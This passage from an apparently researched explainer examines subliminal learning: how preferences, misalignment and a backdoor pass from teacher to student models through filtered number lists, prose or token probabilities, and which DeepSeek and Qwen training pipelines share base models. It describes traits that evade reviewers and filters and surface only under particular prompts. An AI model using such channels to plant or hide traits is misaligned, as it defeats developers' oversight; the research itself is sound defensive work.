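There is much less evidence from larger chat models. Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write one million number sequences, a hundred times as many as in the standard experiment. They then fine-tuned two students on these sequences, one starting from the same Qwen model and the other from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the fine-tuning settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

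Feng and colleagues ran each setting in this experiment once, although smaller experiments with 200,000 sequences and two runs per student showed the same gap. They compare the Llama student with Llama before training but do not report a Llama control trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, so part of the small rise could in principle come from training on number lists of any kind. The rise does agree with an earlier report by Schrodi and colleagues of modest transmission through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

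By contrast, a letter-counting skill did not transfer when Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass it from Qwen3.6 to Nemotron. The student and its control differed by only about seven correct answers in 3,300.

The null result is compatible with the positive ones. In the Pythia and OLMo experiments, between half and six-sevenths of the runs between different base models failed to beat every control, so a test of one pair of models with one set of training settings could easily find no transmission. The Nemotron student also trained on only 11,000 answers, and a skill may be harder to transmit than a preference. The null result still shows that transmission between different bases is far from automatic, even when the same teacher clearly improves a student from its own base.

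On this evidence, if the hypothetical lab trained Base B on text sampled from Assistant 1, a simple preference in Assistant 1 would probably reach the new assistant weakly or not at all. But the lab could not rely on the new base to block transmission completely. In the Pythia experiments, which included tens of thousands of runs between different base models, the largest gains were many times the median. Those gains would matter more than the median to someone who could repeat the attempt often enough.

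The positive results with number lists are about favourite animals, with a smaller set of tests on trees and colours. These experiments did not test whether a harmful disposition would transfer between different base models at a similar rate.

### When the student learns from probabilities

Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested a soft-label form of on-policy distillation. The student receives the first 64 tokens of a document and writes a continuation. At each position, the teacher computes a probability for every next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A filter discards prompts and continuations that mention the animal or words associated with it. Control students train the same way with a teacher whose fine-tuning documents never mentioned animals.

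The main comparison used ten versions of Pythia-160M as both teachers and students, giving 100 combinations each for bears and lions. Tests of four other animals used fewer combinations. Every student ended with a stronger preference than its control, and students with the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. In the hard-label result, by contrast, the same family of models showed an average advantage of up to 45 points.

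The researchers then tested 30 pairs of different models with a preference for bears. The pairs included Pythia models of several sizes, Pythia with a version of OLMo released by the chip company AMD, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. They counted a transfer as successful if the average gain was at least 2 points and its 95% confidence interval was above zero. By that standard, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 pairs. In the four failures, the student was the smallest model, Pythia-160M, and the teacher had at least a billion weights. The preference did pass from Pythia-160M to every larger Pythia student up to 2.8 billion weights, so the difference in size alone does not explain the failures.

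In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference for bears from the unrelated teacher than from a teacher built on its own base. The difference was about 30 points when the AMD model taught two of the Pythia models. Stronger preferences in the unrelated teachers explain only some of these cases, because in five of the 13 the unrelated teacher had a weaker preference for bears than the same-base teacher.

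The method requires compatible tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens. A teacher's probability for token 5,000 is useful only if token 5,000 stands for the same piece of text in the student. For teacher-student pairs from different families, the researchers used only the tokens that were the same in both tokenizers. A lab that replaced its tokenizer along with its base model would lose some of this overlap and might have to adapt the method to use it at all.

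There is probably no same-base advantage because the teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including words that never appear in the text. Suppose the student generates "In the garden we saw a bird". Before the last word, a teacher with a preference for bears might give "bear" a much higher probability than an ordinary model would. The text passes the filter because it doesn't contain the word "bear", but the training step still raises the probability the student gives "bear".

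To see how much this contributes, the researchers used a variant of the method that trains on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Bear-related words appeared in the bear-preferring teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in its untuned base model's. Transmission fell sharply when the researchers removed 43 tokens that name common animals from the calculation. The student's preference still exceeded its control's when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, but almost none of the effect remained when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M.

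After the researchers removed the animal names, a shared base seemed to matter again. The evidence is limited because they report this test for only one pair of different models, in one direction. They also could not remove every related word, and a few spellings of "bear" stayed in the calculation because they consist of more than one token. Still, the result suggests that much of the cross-model effect in soft-label distillation comes from explicit references to bears in the teacher's probabilities, rather than from a hidden signal like the one in the number experiments. Any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn from those references.

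A newly pretrained base would give little protection if the lab distilled an older assistant into it through full probabilities. For someone defending a training pipeline, this matters as much as the weak effect in hard-label distillation. The student's text can be innocent, so reviewing it would not reveal the trait. A reviewer could measure the teacher's probabilities for trait-related words, but would need some idea of which trait to look for.

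### Faint traces of meaning

Students from other model families can pick up a model's preference by training on its ordinary prose, even after filters have removed every explicit mention of the preference. The students train on sampled text, as in the number experiments, so the probabilities of trait words cannot be the cause. The leading explanation is that the filters miss faint traces of the preference in the text's meaning. Feng and colleagues attribute this explanation to Arthur Conmy and to Helena Casademunt and colleagues. They add that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data.

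Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a published set of answers from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. They listed words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one answer in 200 contained at least one of them. A language model had already checked the answers as part of the original filtering. When Feng and colleagues repeated the check with a different model on a sample of the answers that had passed, it rejected about half of the answers that contained a listed word, but only 2% of the others.

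They then generated a new set of answers and filtered it with the second model. Students trained on this set named Catholicism about half as often as before. This was a single run, but it suggests that traces of meaning carried a substantial part of the preference. The remaining half may come from traces that the second model also missed, or from something else.

Such traces may be a different channel from the one in the number experiments. Any model trained on human writing has some connection between "reverence" and religion, so a student can learn from the word regardless of its base model. A number such as 417 has no comparable meaning, and any connection it has with an animal depends on the particular model's weights. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found that the numbers with the most influence on a model's stated favourite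 animal vary between models, even when the models share a training recipe and differ only in their random initial weights or data order. The note is preliminary, and Paulo is also an author of the Pythia study.

The failure to transfer letter-counting ability from Qwen to Nemotron also fits this picture. The training data was ordinary prose, which could have carried traces of meaning. But skill at counting letters has no obvious tone or vocabulary that would show up in an answer about cooking or history, so a student with a different base model would have had little to learn from.

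The two channels are not fully separate. Number lists sometimes affect a student from another base, which should not happen if the connection between numbers and animals were entirely specific to each model. Models may share a few such connections because people do. For example, anyone who knows the film *101 Dalmatians* might link 101 with dogs. In that case, models trained on the same text should transmit preferences more easily, but a shared text collection made no significant difference in the OLMo experiments. This is weak evidence against the idea, because all three collections draw heavily on the same public web pages and may teach similar connections.

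The two channels may also work similarly inside the student. In both, each example shifts the weights slightly, and the shifts add up over thousands of examples. The channels would then differ in whether an example shifts every model in roughly the same direction or only models with particular weights. Feng and colleagues say it is still debated whether the two share a mechanism.

The distinction matters for monitoring. In a LessWrong discussion of *subliminal learning across models*, one commenter worried that a monitor built on a different base model might be unable to detect a signal specific to the teacher's weights, but guessed that traces of meaning would be easier to catch. Feng and colleagues' second filter gives that guess some support, since it used a model from another company and found many traces that the first filter had missed. If the worry about model-specific signals is also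 right, an outside model is least able to check the data that depends most on a shared base.

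## Which lab pipelines meet the condition

A lab can use its existing models to train new ones in several ways, which differ in the weights that teacher and student share. Technical reports from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba describe most of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model partly on text from its own checkpoints. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) covers a later model that learned from a group of specialist models and inherited weights from its predecessor. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes a method for training small models with large ones.

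The table sorts these pipelines into five types. The match is exact if teacher and student started from the same base model, and partial if one base is a further-pretrained version of the other.

| Pipeline | What teacher and student share | Documented example | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-retraining:** a post-trained checkpoint writes data, and the lab trains the checkpoint's own base on it | The base model | *DeepSeek-R1*: a checkpoint wrote about 600,000 samples for its own base | Exactly |
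| **Specialists:** several models tuned from one base write data for a final model on that base | The base model | *DeepSeek-V3.2*: specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields | Exactly |
| **Continued pretraining:** a successor extends the old base and learns from the old model | An earlier stage of the student's base | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for the inherited weights only | Partly |
| **Fresh pretraining:** a successor has a new base but uses the old model's outputs | No weights | *DeepSeek-R1*: the older DeepSeek-V2.5 helped to write tests for coding problems | No |
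| **Large-to-small:** a large model teaches a smaller one | Normally no weights | *Qwen3 Technical Report*: two large models taught six smaller ones | No |

### One dataset with seven students

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which also underlies V3, the company's general-purpose assistant. While developing R1, DeepSeek twice went back to V3-Base and trained it on text from models descended from it.

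DeepSeek first trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning, without example answers to imitate. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek had it write several solutions to each of a few thousand problems and kept the readable ones with correct final answers. V3 then tidied the reasoning and the summaries. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this collection, then trained the result further with reinforcement learning.

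The checkpoint from this stage generated solutions to a larger set of problems. DeepSeek again kept only the correct and readable ones, about 600,000 in total. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many of them from V3's fine-tuning data. It then fine-tuned V3-Base, rather than the checkpoint, on all 800,000 samples. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

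The match is exact because the checkpoint that wrote the 600,000 solutions and the student that learned from them both started from DeepSeek's V3-Base. Returning to the base model discards the checkpoint's weights, but any odd disposition the checkpoint picked up during reinforcement learning could still reach the student, even if a developer regards the return as a clean start. The student trains on the checkpoint's text and has the base model most likely to acquire a trait from it.

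DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six models from other companies. Four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and two were versions of Meta's Llama, with 8 and 70 billion. All six are far smaller than V3-Base, so none can have started from its weights. Training on these samples therefore meets the shared-base condition for V3-Base but not for the Qwen and Llama models.

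A reviewer cannot tell whether a dataset meets the condition without knowing which model will be trained on it. If one team approves samples for a student with an unrelated base, and another team later uses them to train a model that shares the teacher's base, the first approval no longer covers the risk.

The Qwen and Llama students became better at reasoning, which is compatible with the condition because the worked solutions spell out the reasoning, so a student with any base can learn from them. The benchmark scores in *DeepSeek-R1* do not measure hidden traits. Comparing R1 with the six other students would not isolate the effect of the base model either, since R1 is much larger and went through another round of reinforcement learning.

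V3 also judged answers. For some problems, it decided whether the checkpoint's answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. It also chose the better of two answers in the 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek used to train a reward model. That model then scored many of R1's answers during the second round of reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 have the same base, so the condition holds here too. But a verdict on a whole answer contains far less information than the answer's text or a full set of token probabilities. The experiments with number lists and probabilities do not show whether such verdicts could transmit a hidden trait.

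DeepSeek has good practical reasons to reuse its own models this way. It estimates that creating the supervised data accounted for only about 3% of the $294,000 combined cost of R1-Zero and R1. That total excludes pretraining V3-Base, a step a lab avoids repeating when it reuses an existing base.

### Specialists on a common base

For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools. It fine-tuned every specialist from the same V3.2 base checkpoint and put each through extensive reinforcement learning. The specialists then wrote training data in their own fields for the final model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement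 learning closed the gap.

The final V3.2 model was post-trained from the same base as the specialists, so each specialist meets the condition exactly. This setup resembles the number experiment, except that the student has many teachers. A trait found only in the programming specialist would reach the student only through the programming data, while the rest of the student's training data would come from models without the trait. How much that dilutes the effect depends on the data mix, not the base.

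Starting from identical weights is also weaker evidence of transmission for these specialist teachers than for the teachers in the number experiment. There, a teacher given a system prompt to love cats has the same weights as its student, and a lightly fine-tuned teacher's weights differ only slightly. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much computing power for V3.2's post-training as for its pretraining, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps. Training on this scale may change the teacher too much for the first-order argument to apply. The experiments with small preferences therefore do not show how strongly a trait would pass from a specialist to the final model.

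Self-retraining and specialist training can both happen within one model generation. To meet the condition, a lab only needs to use a base more than once before replacing it.

### Successors that extend an old base

A lab can also extend its old base instead of replacing it. DeepSeek built V3.2's base from a base checkpoint of its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. It added a component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to, to reduce the computation needed for long texts. It first trained the new component on 2.1 billion tokens with all other weights frozen. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as it had used to pretrain V3.

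V3.2 is documented as a descendant of V3.1-Terminus. Most of its weights developed from the older model's starting weights, but it also has a new component with no counterpart in that model. If V3.1-Terminus had also written training data for V3.2, the teacher's base would have been an ancestor of the student's. The inheritance isn't evidence that this happened, since the teachers DeepSeek describes are specialists on the new base.

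The first-order argument may not apply to such a pair, because it holds only when the starting points differ slightly. Training on nearly a trillion tokens could easily make the difference too large.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested models from different stages of one pretraining run. It took 13 checkpoints from the second half of a Pythia model's pretraining, between steps 75,000 and 143,000, and repeated the number experiment for a dog preference with every teacher-student pairing, a grid of 169 combinations. It also included similar grids for nine other versions of the model, and for three other animals in the original version.

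Early in pretraining, transmission was weak even when teacher and student came from the same checkpoint. It rose sharply later, at a point that differed between pretraining runs. Teachers built on early checkpoints already had an almost perfect preference for the animal, so unsuccessful teachers do not explain the weak early results. Sharing a checkpoint was therefore not enough for strong transmission.

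The grid also showed that some checkpoints were better teachers than students. Number lists from the checkpoint at step 85,000 gave later checkpoints a stronger preference for dogs than they gave the step-85,000 checkpoint itself. As a student, that checkpoint acquired little from any teacher. The researchers summarised the grids with a formula:

transfer ≈ a × b + c · exp(−d/L)

Here a is how strongly the teacher checkpoint transmits traits, b is how strongly the student checkpoint picks them up, and d is the number of pretraining steps between the two. The second term is a correction for proximity, which is largest when the checkpoints are the same and shrinks as d grows. The constant c sets the size of the correction, and L sets how quickly it shrinks.

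For example, suppose an old checkpoint has a sender strength of 3 and a receiver strength of 1, while its successor has strengths of 4 and 5. If we ignore proximity, a teacher built on the old checkpoint has an effect of 3 × 1 = 3 on a student built on the same checkpoint, but 3 × 5 = 15 on a student built on the successor. A teacher built on the successor has an effect of 4 × 1 = 4 on a student built on the old checkpoint. The proximity term is the same in both directions, so it cannot produce the difference between 15 and 4.

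The full formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the 13 Pythia grids. When the researchers fitted it to some combinations and predicted the rest, it accounted for 90% to 97%. The product a × b alone accounted for 85% to 97%, so proximity usually mattered much less than the separate strengths of the two checkpoints. A formula that depended only on the less mature checkpoint fitted less well and could not explain why swapping teacher and student changed the result.

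The formula worked similarly well for three of four OLMo pretraining runs. In the fourth, it explained only about 70% of the variation in combinations not used to fit it, so some pairs of checkpoints can depart from the pattern.

If these results carry over to large models, continued pretraining would not steadily reduce a successor's susceptibility to its predecessor's traits. The successor could even acquire a trait more readily than a fresh copy of the old base would. So if a lab tested an old model's outputs by training a copy of that model's base on them, finding no unwanted traits would not show that the outputs were safe for the successor, because the old base might be less susceptible.

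Soft-label distillation showed the same separation between sending and receiving a trait, but much earlier in pretraining. In all 33 grids made with this method, a teacher built on the step-2,000 checkpoint passed a preference for bears to students from much later checkpoints. Later teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to students from step 2,000. A lab is unlikely to build a product on a checkpoint from the first 2% of pretraining, so these grids matter mainly as a second sign that the two abilities develop separately.

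The form of the signal can also change during pretraining. Number frequencies alone carried roughly all of the dog preference between models at steps 115,000 and 125,000, but only 62% of it at the final checkpoint. The difference depended mainly on the teacher's stage of pretraining, since changing the student's stage had little effect. A check for unusual number frequencies might therefore catch the signal from one version of a model and miss much of it in the next.

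Continued pretraining only partly meets the shared-base condition, and it is uncertain how much this partial match matters in a commercial pipeline. The grids cover uninterrupted pretraining runs of small models, whereas a company that extends a finished base may also change the learning rate, the data or, as in V3.2, the architecture. Still, the grids suggest that a lab should not treat an extended base as a new one.

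### Freshly pretrained successors

If a lab pretrains a new base from random weights, the successor shares no trained weights with the old model. It can still learn from the old model's outputs, which may enter its training at several points.

DeepSeek's older model V2.5 played a small part of this kind in the development of R1. DeepSeek had V2.5 write programs that generated test cases for several thousand programming problems. It then discarded the tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed faulty ones. V2.5 thus influenced which answers counted as correct, but R1 did not learn by imitating V2.5's text. An old model can therefore contribute to a successor on a new base, but this route seems even less likely to transmit a hidden trait than V3's judgments of whole answers.

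Old outputs can also enter pretraining data. DeepSeek states that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A company whose assistants are widely used could similarly collect its own assistants' answers when it gathers web text for its next base model. Neither the company nor an outsider could easily tell how many it had collected.

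A lab may also use a teacher deliberately during pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports experiments in which small models learned from a teacher as they were pretrained. A teacher weaker than the student could still improve it, and larger teachers did not always give better results. In runs of 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion weights produced a better student than one with 8 billion. These were research models, not a company's products, but the findings mean that an old model can still be a useful teacher after a lab can build a stronger one.

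A model pretrained from scratch does not meet the shared-base condition. This probably weakens trait transmission through text sampled from the old model, but it gives little protection if the lab trains the new model on the old model's full output probabilities.

Any protection also applies only to data from models on the old base. Suppose the hypothetical lab pretrains Base B and trains a first draft of Assistant 2 on answers from Assistant 1, which has a different base. If the draft then generates better answers and the lab trains a fresh copy of Base B on them, the second step is self-retraining, and the bases match exactly. V3-Base went through this cycle twice on the way to R1. Pretraining a new base for every generation would therefore prevent same-base training across generations but not within them.

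Fine-tuning datasets can weaken the separation further because they may outlast the models that wrote them. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. Both models had the same base, but a lab could also reuse a dataset to train a model with a new base. The old model would then still be a teacher, even if the lab had stopped running it. To find such cases, the lab would need a record of which model wrote each sample.

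### Large models that teach small ones

Many companies offer models in a range of sizes, and training each one separately is expensive. Alibaba put its large Qwen3 models through full post-training, then used two of them, with 32 and 235 billion weights, to teach six smaller ones with between 0.6 and 30 billion.

The first training phase is hard-label distillation, and the second is on-policy distillation with soft labels. Alibaba used the approach again for a family of models that process images as well as text. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it greatly reduced the cost and effort of building the smaller versions.

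Two models of different sizes cannot start from the same weights, so training a small model on a large one's outputs normally fails the shared-base condition. A possible exception is a small model made by removing layers or units from the large one. Its remaining weights would come from the teacher's base, so the two models would partly match.

The mismatch probably offers some protection in the first phase of Alibaba's method. The second phase is more worrying because it resembles the soft-label experiments in which a preference for bears passed between most pairs of unrelated models. In one of those experiments, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the base of Qwen3's smallest student, acquired the preference from a teacher built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of the previous generation.

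That teacher was about the same size as its student. None of the experiments tested a gap like the one between a teacher with 235 billion weights and a student with 0.6 billion, and the few failures all involved a much larger teacher, so it is unclear how much of a large teacher's hidden trait the smallest Qwen3 models could acquire. Even so, a lab that checked only whether teacher and student shared a base would mark this pipeline as safe for the wrong reason.

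### Why a version name is not enough

A model's name does not show which kind of pipeline produced it. R1 has a different name from V3 but was built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has R1 in its name, but its base came from Meta. V3.2's base had nearly a trillion more tokens of pretraining than V3.1's and a new architectural component, although its name sounds like a minor update. The Qwen3 models share a family name, but the small ones do not have the weights of the large ones.

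Even a description of the teacher may not show whether it shared the student's base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 learned to reason from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". This was almost certainly a model other than the published R1, because the published R1's own training used V3's data and judgements. The phrase "R1 series" does not identify the teacher's base. If it was V3-Base, teacher and student had exactly the same base. If it was an older base, V3 was a newly pretrained successor that learned from an old model, and the bases differed.

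Technical reports also use the word "base" in different ways. In its list of the six Qwen and Llama students, *DeepSeek-R1* calls Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a "base model", though Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. Here "base" means the model DeepSeek's own fine-tuning started from. A reader who takes it to mean a model that has only been pretrained could misclassify a model.

Behaviour is no better as a guide. DeepSeek compared V3.1-Terminus with V3.2-Exp, an experimental release with V3.2's architecture, and users rated them almost equally, although the weights had changed considerably. Models that behave very differently can also share a base, as R1 and V3 do.

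DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models and describe their training in unusual detail. Their reports from 2024 and 2025 show that exact matches occur in the ordinary development of widely used models, but not how common such matches are at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose pipelines may differ. A new version of GPT, Claude or Gemini could in principle belong to any of the five types, or to several at once, as V3.2 does. An outsider cannot tell which from the version number alone.

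People inside a lab can look at its training records. For each run, they would need to know which weights it started from, which models wrote or scored the data, which weights those models started from, and whether the student learned from sampled text or from probabilities. Records can be wrong, as the mislabelled Pythia models show, so a lab should compare the stored weights when the answer matters.

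## What else limits transmission in training

Transmission often fails even when teacher and student share a base, as Assistant 1 and Assistant 2 do. It also depends on the student's training method, its training data and any later training. Researchers have studied the training method closely but have hardly studied the effect of later training.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on chat models trained the student with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model keeps its weights in large tables. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a table W, while LoRA leaves W fixed and learns an addition to it:

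new table = W + (α/r) × BA

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, and A is a short, wide table with r rows, where r is the rank. α sets the size of the addition. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while rank-8 LoRA adjusts only 64,000. A low rank therefore leaves the student few directions in which to change.

Nief and colleagues found that transmission first rose with LoRA rank and then fell. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they called it a LoRA artifact. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only under low-rank training, in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. But their fully fine-tuned students could still learn a steered teacher's vector, though more weakly and less consistently, so they interpreted full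 fine-tuning as weakening the process until it no longer shows in behaviour.

Feng and colleagues showed that neither group's result holds at every scale. If either did, a lab that updates all the weights in its main training runs would have little to fear from number lists. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transmission declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 instead of rising and then falling. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%.

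When they then increased the data to 500,000 different lists, students strongly acquired the preference at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. In a similar test with owls, the rank-2 student named the owl in 98% of answers after 250,000 lists, and the rank-256 student did so in 96%. A fully fine-tuned student reached 86% after a million lists. The preference for dogs needed a million lists under full fine-tuning. Updating all the weights therefore increases the data needed to transmit a simple preference but does not prevent transmission.

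Transmission requires many different lists, not just more passes through the same ones. Students trained for 40 passes on the same 10,000 lists memorised them within the first few. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at high ranks it stayed below the level reached after two passes through 25,800 different lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can fit a small dataset by memorising each example. A larger dataset, or a more tightly constrained student, favours a simpler solution that fits all the lists at once, and the teacher's preference seems to be part of that solution.

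Penalties that hold the trained weights near their starting values had the same effect as a lower rank. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named cats without such a penalty, but named them in about 80% of its answers when the researchers added one. The restriction made an unintended change much more likely here, although a developer might expect it to prevent such changes.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a lab would see by accident, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, whereas a lab would choose the rate that works best for its own task. When the researchers instead chose the rate at which students best predicted unseen number lists, students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs stayed weak at every rank. The choice of learning rate mattered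 much less when the training data were ordinary written answers.

Learning rates also explain why some traits had seemed unable to pass between identical models. Blank and colleagues' students never acquired a preference for rabbits or frogs, but rank-1 students trained at a tuned learning rate acquired these preferences strongly in Feng and colleagues' experiments. A preference for leopards still transferred unreliably.

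Full fine-tuning may be a more serious obstacle for complicated traits. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment with a backdoor that makes a model answer in French when a question contains a woman's name. LoRA students partly acquired the backdoor. A fully fine-tuned student did not acquire it at any learning rate tried, although it matched the teacher's probabilities on the number lists as well as the LoRA students did. Fully fine-tuned students also gained about half as much letter-counting skill as LoRA students. Neither experiment varied the amount of data, so more data might close these gaps, as it did for animal preferences.

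### The optimizer

Researchers have also disagreed about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small but consistent gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones.

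In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students trained with plain SGD fitted the number lists about as well as those trained with Adam but acquired no preference. The gradients contained a small, consistent push towards the teacher's steering vector, but a few LoRA weights with very large gradients outweighed it. When the researchers froze those weights and trained the rest at a single learning rate, the preference appeared.

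According to Feng and colleagues, Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. The amount of data may again explain much of the disagreement. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, where every student trained for 4,500 steps, an SGD student acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. An AdamW student acquired it from both datasets.

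The first-order argument guarantees only that the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. The movement may be too small to change the student's behaviour, so the argument is consistent with transmission failing under SGD. Weak transmission under SGD does not protect a lab that uses Adam.

### Subject matter and context

The choice of the teacher's prompts can weaken transmission considerably. Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers to give harmful answers to medical or sports questions, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. One set covered 29 everyday topics, and the other consisted of mathematics problems. The table gives the average share of test answers that were misaligned.

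| How the student learned | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text (hard labels) | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own text (on-policy) | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities (soft labels) | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The teachers gave such answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model 6.7%. The mathematics set was about six times larger, so a shortage of examples does not explain its weaker effect. A dataset of mostly worked solutions, like the one DeepSeek built for R1, might therefore carry less of a trait than general conversation. It might still carry some, since even the mathematics students were several times more misaligned than the original model.

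Some of the transfer through everyday prompts may have come from faint traces of meaning that the filter missed. An experiment with on-policy distillation gives some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Askin and colleagues removed every misaligned answer from the student's own text before each update, which discarded 15–20% of the samples, and the student still became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

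Other kinds of task also transmit traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that an animal preference passed to same-base LoRA students in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested. In two of them, which involved written-out reasoning, the preference hardly appeared in answers to the standard test questions.

A student may acquire a preference but express it only in settings that resemble its training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt.

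A lab that deploys its assistant under many system prompts might therefore rarely see a trait that the assistant acquired under one, but not seeing the trait is poor evidence that it is absent. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed an owl preference along chains of Qwen students and tested the last student in each of three chains. These students named owls in 38 of 180 answers under the system prompt used in training, and in none with an empty prompt. Their activations had nevertheless shifted in the direction of the original owl-loving teachers on every test question. Adding a student's shift to the untrained model made that model name owls even with the empty prompt.

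Production training uses more varied prompts than these experiments did. That variety might keep a trait from becoming tied to one context, or it might weaken the signal overall, but the experiments do not show which.

Base models also differ in susceptibility. Nief and colleagues saw no transmission in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered two teachers to different degrees, trained students on harmless data, and tested them on harmful requests. Qwen2.5 students took on up to 61% of the teacher's behaviour. Llama-2 students took on 25–32%, and only after the steering passed a certain strength. Chance also affects transmission. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the random seed used to generate the number lists affected the result much more than the seed used in training.

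### Mixed and diluted data

In the standard experiment, every training example comes from the teacher with the trait. A lab's dataset usually has several sources, most of which would presumably lack the trait.

Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from different teachers could suppress transmission even when every teacher had the trait. When they combined number lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same preference, the student typically failed to acquire it. This fits the idea that each base model leaves its own kind of trace, since the second teacher should have reinforced the first if the lists had carried the preference in a form that any model could learn from. Rewording the prompts also mostly suppressed the effect, even when the biased teacher reworded them.

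The result for mixed teachers does not cover DeepSeek-V3.2's specialists, which share a base. Their traces might be compatible with each other, unlike Qwen's and Gemma's. No one seems to have tested this.

Recent evidence on rewording the training data is less reassuring. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many configurations. Freezing some of the student's layers, another proposed defence, only partly reduced transmission, and freezing more layers made the student learn its intended task less well. The results varied by model and trait, which may explain why a defence can appear reliable in one study but not in another.

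Feng and colleagues tested dilution more directly, using ordinary written answers instead of number lists. For a fixed set of prompts, they took some answers from a teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan and used clean answers for the rest. As the Reagan teacher's share of the answers fell, the student's preference weakened at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Below a certain share, students favoured Reagan no more than the untrained model did.

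Because the total number of prompts stayed the same, a smaller share also meant fewer affected examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the student needs a minimum proportion or a minimum number. If a lab makes a dataset ten times bigger while still drawing 5% of it from an affected teacher, the dataset will contain ten times as many affected examples. If transmission depends on the number, large datasets offer much less safety than the percentage suggests. The experiment also ran only once at each setting, and the written answers may have carried traces of meaning, so the results may not apply to number lists.

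Filtering can reduce the number of affected examples by accident. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving teachers with the same procedure and different random seeds. All eight named owls in every test answer, but the share of their output that passed a numbers-only filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher replied mostly in words, so few of its examples reached the next student, and the trait disappeared. The filter was meant to remove badly formatted answers, and it stopped the trait only because it left little data.

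### Comparison with production datasets

No public experiment has looked for a subliminal trait in a production-scale distillation run, so any comparison with a real pipeline is an inference. For DeepSeek's R1, a checkpoint wrote roughly 600,000 samples to train its own base model, slightly more than the 500,000 lists from which a fully fine-tuned student strongly acquired a preference for cats. Each worked solution is also far longer than a list of ten numbers. Full fine-tuning alone would therefore probably not prevent a simple preference from being transmitted in a run of that size.

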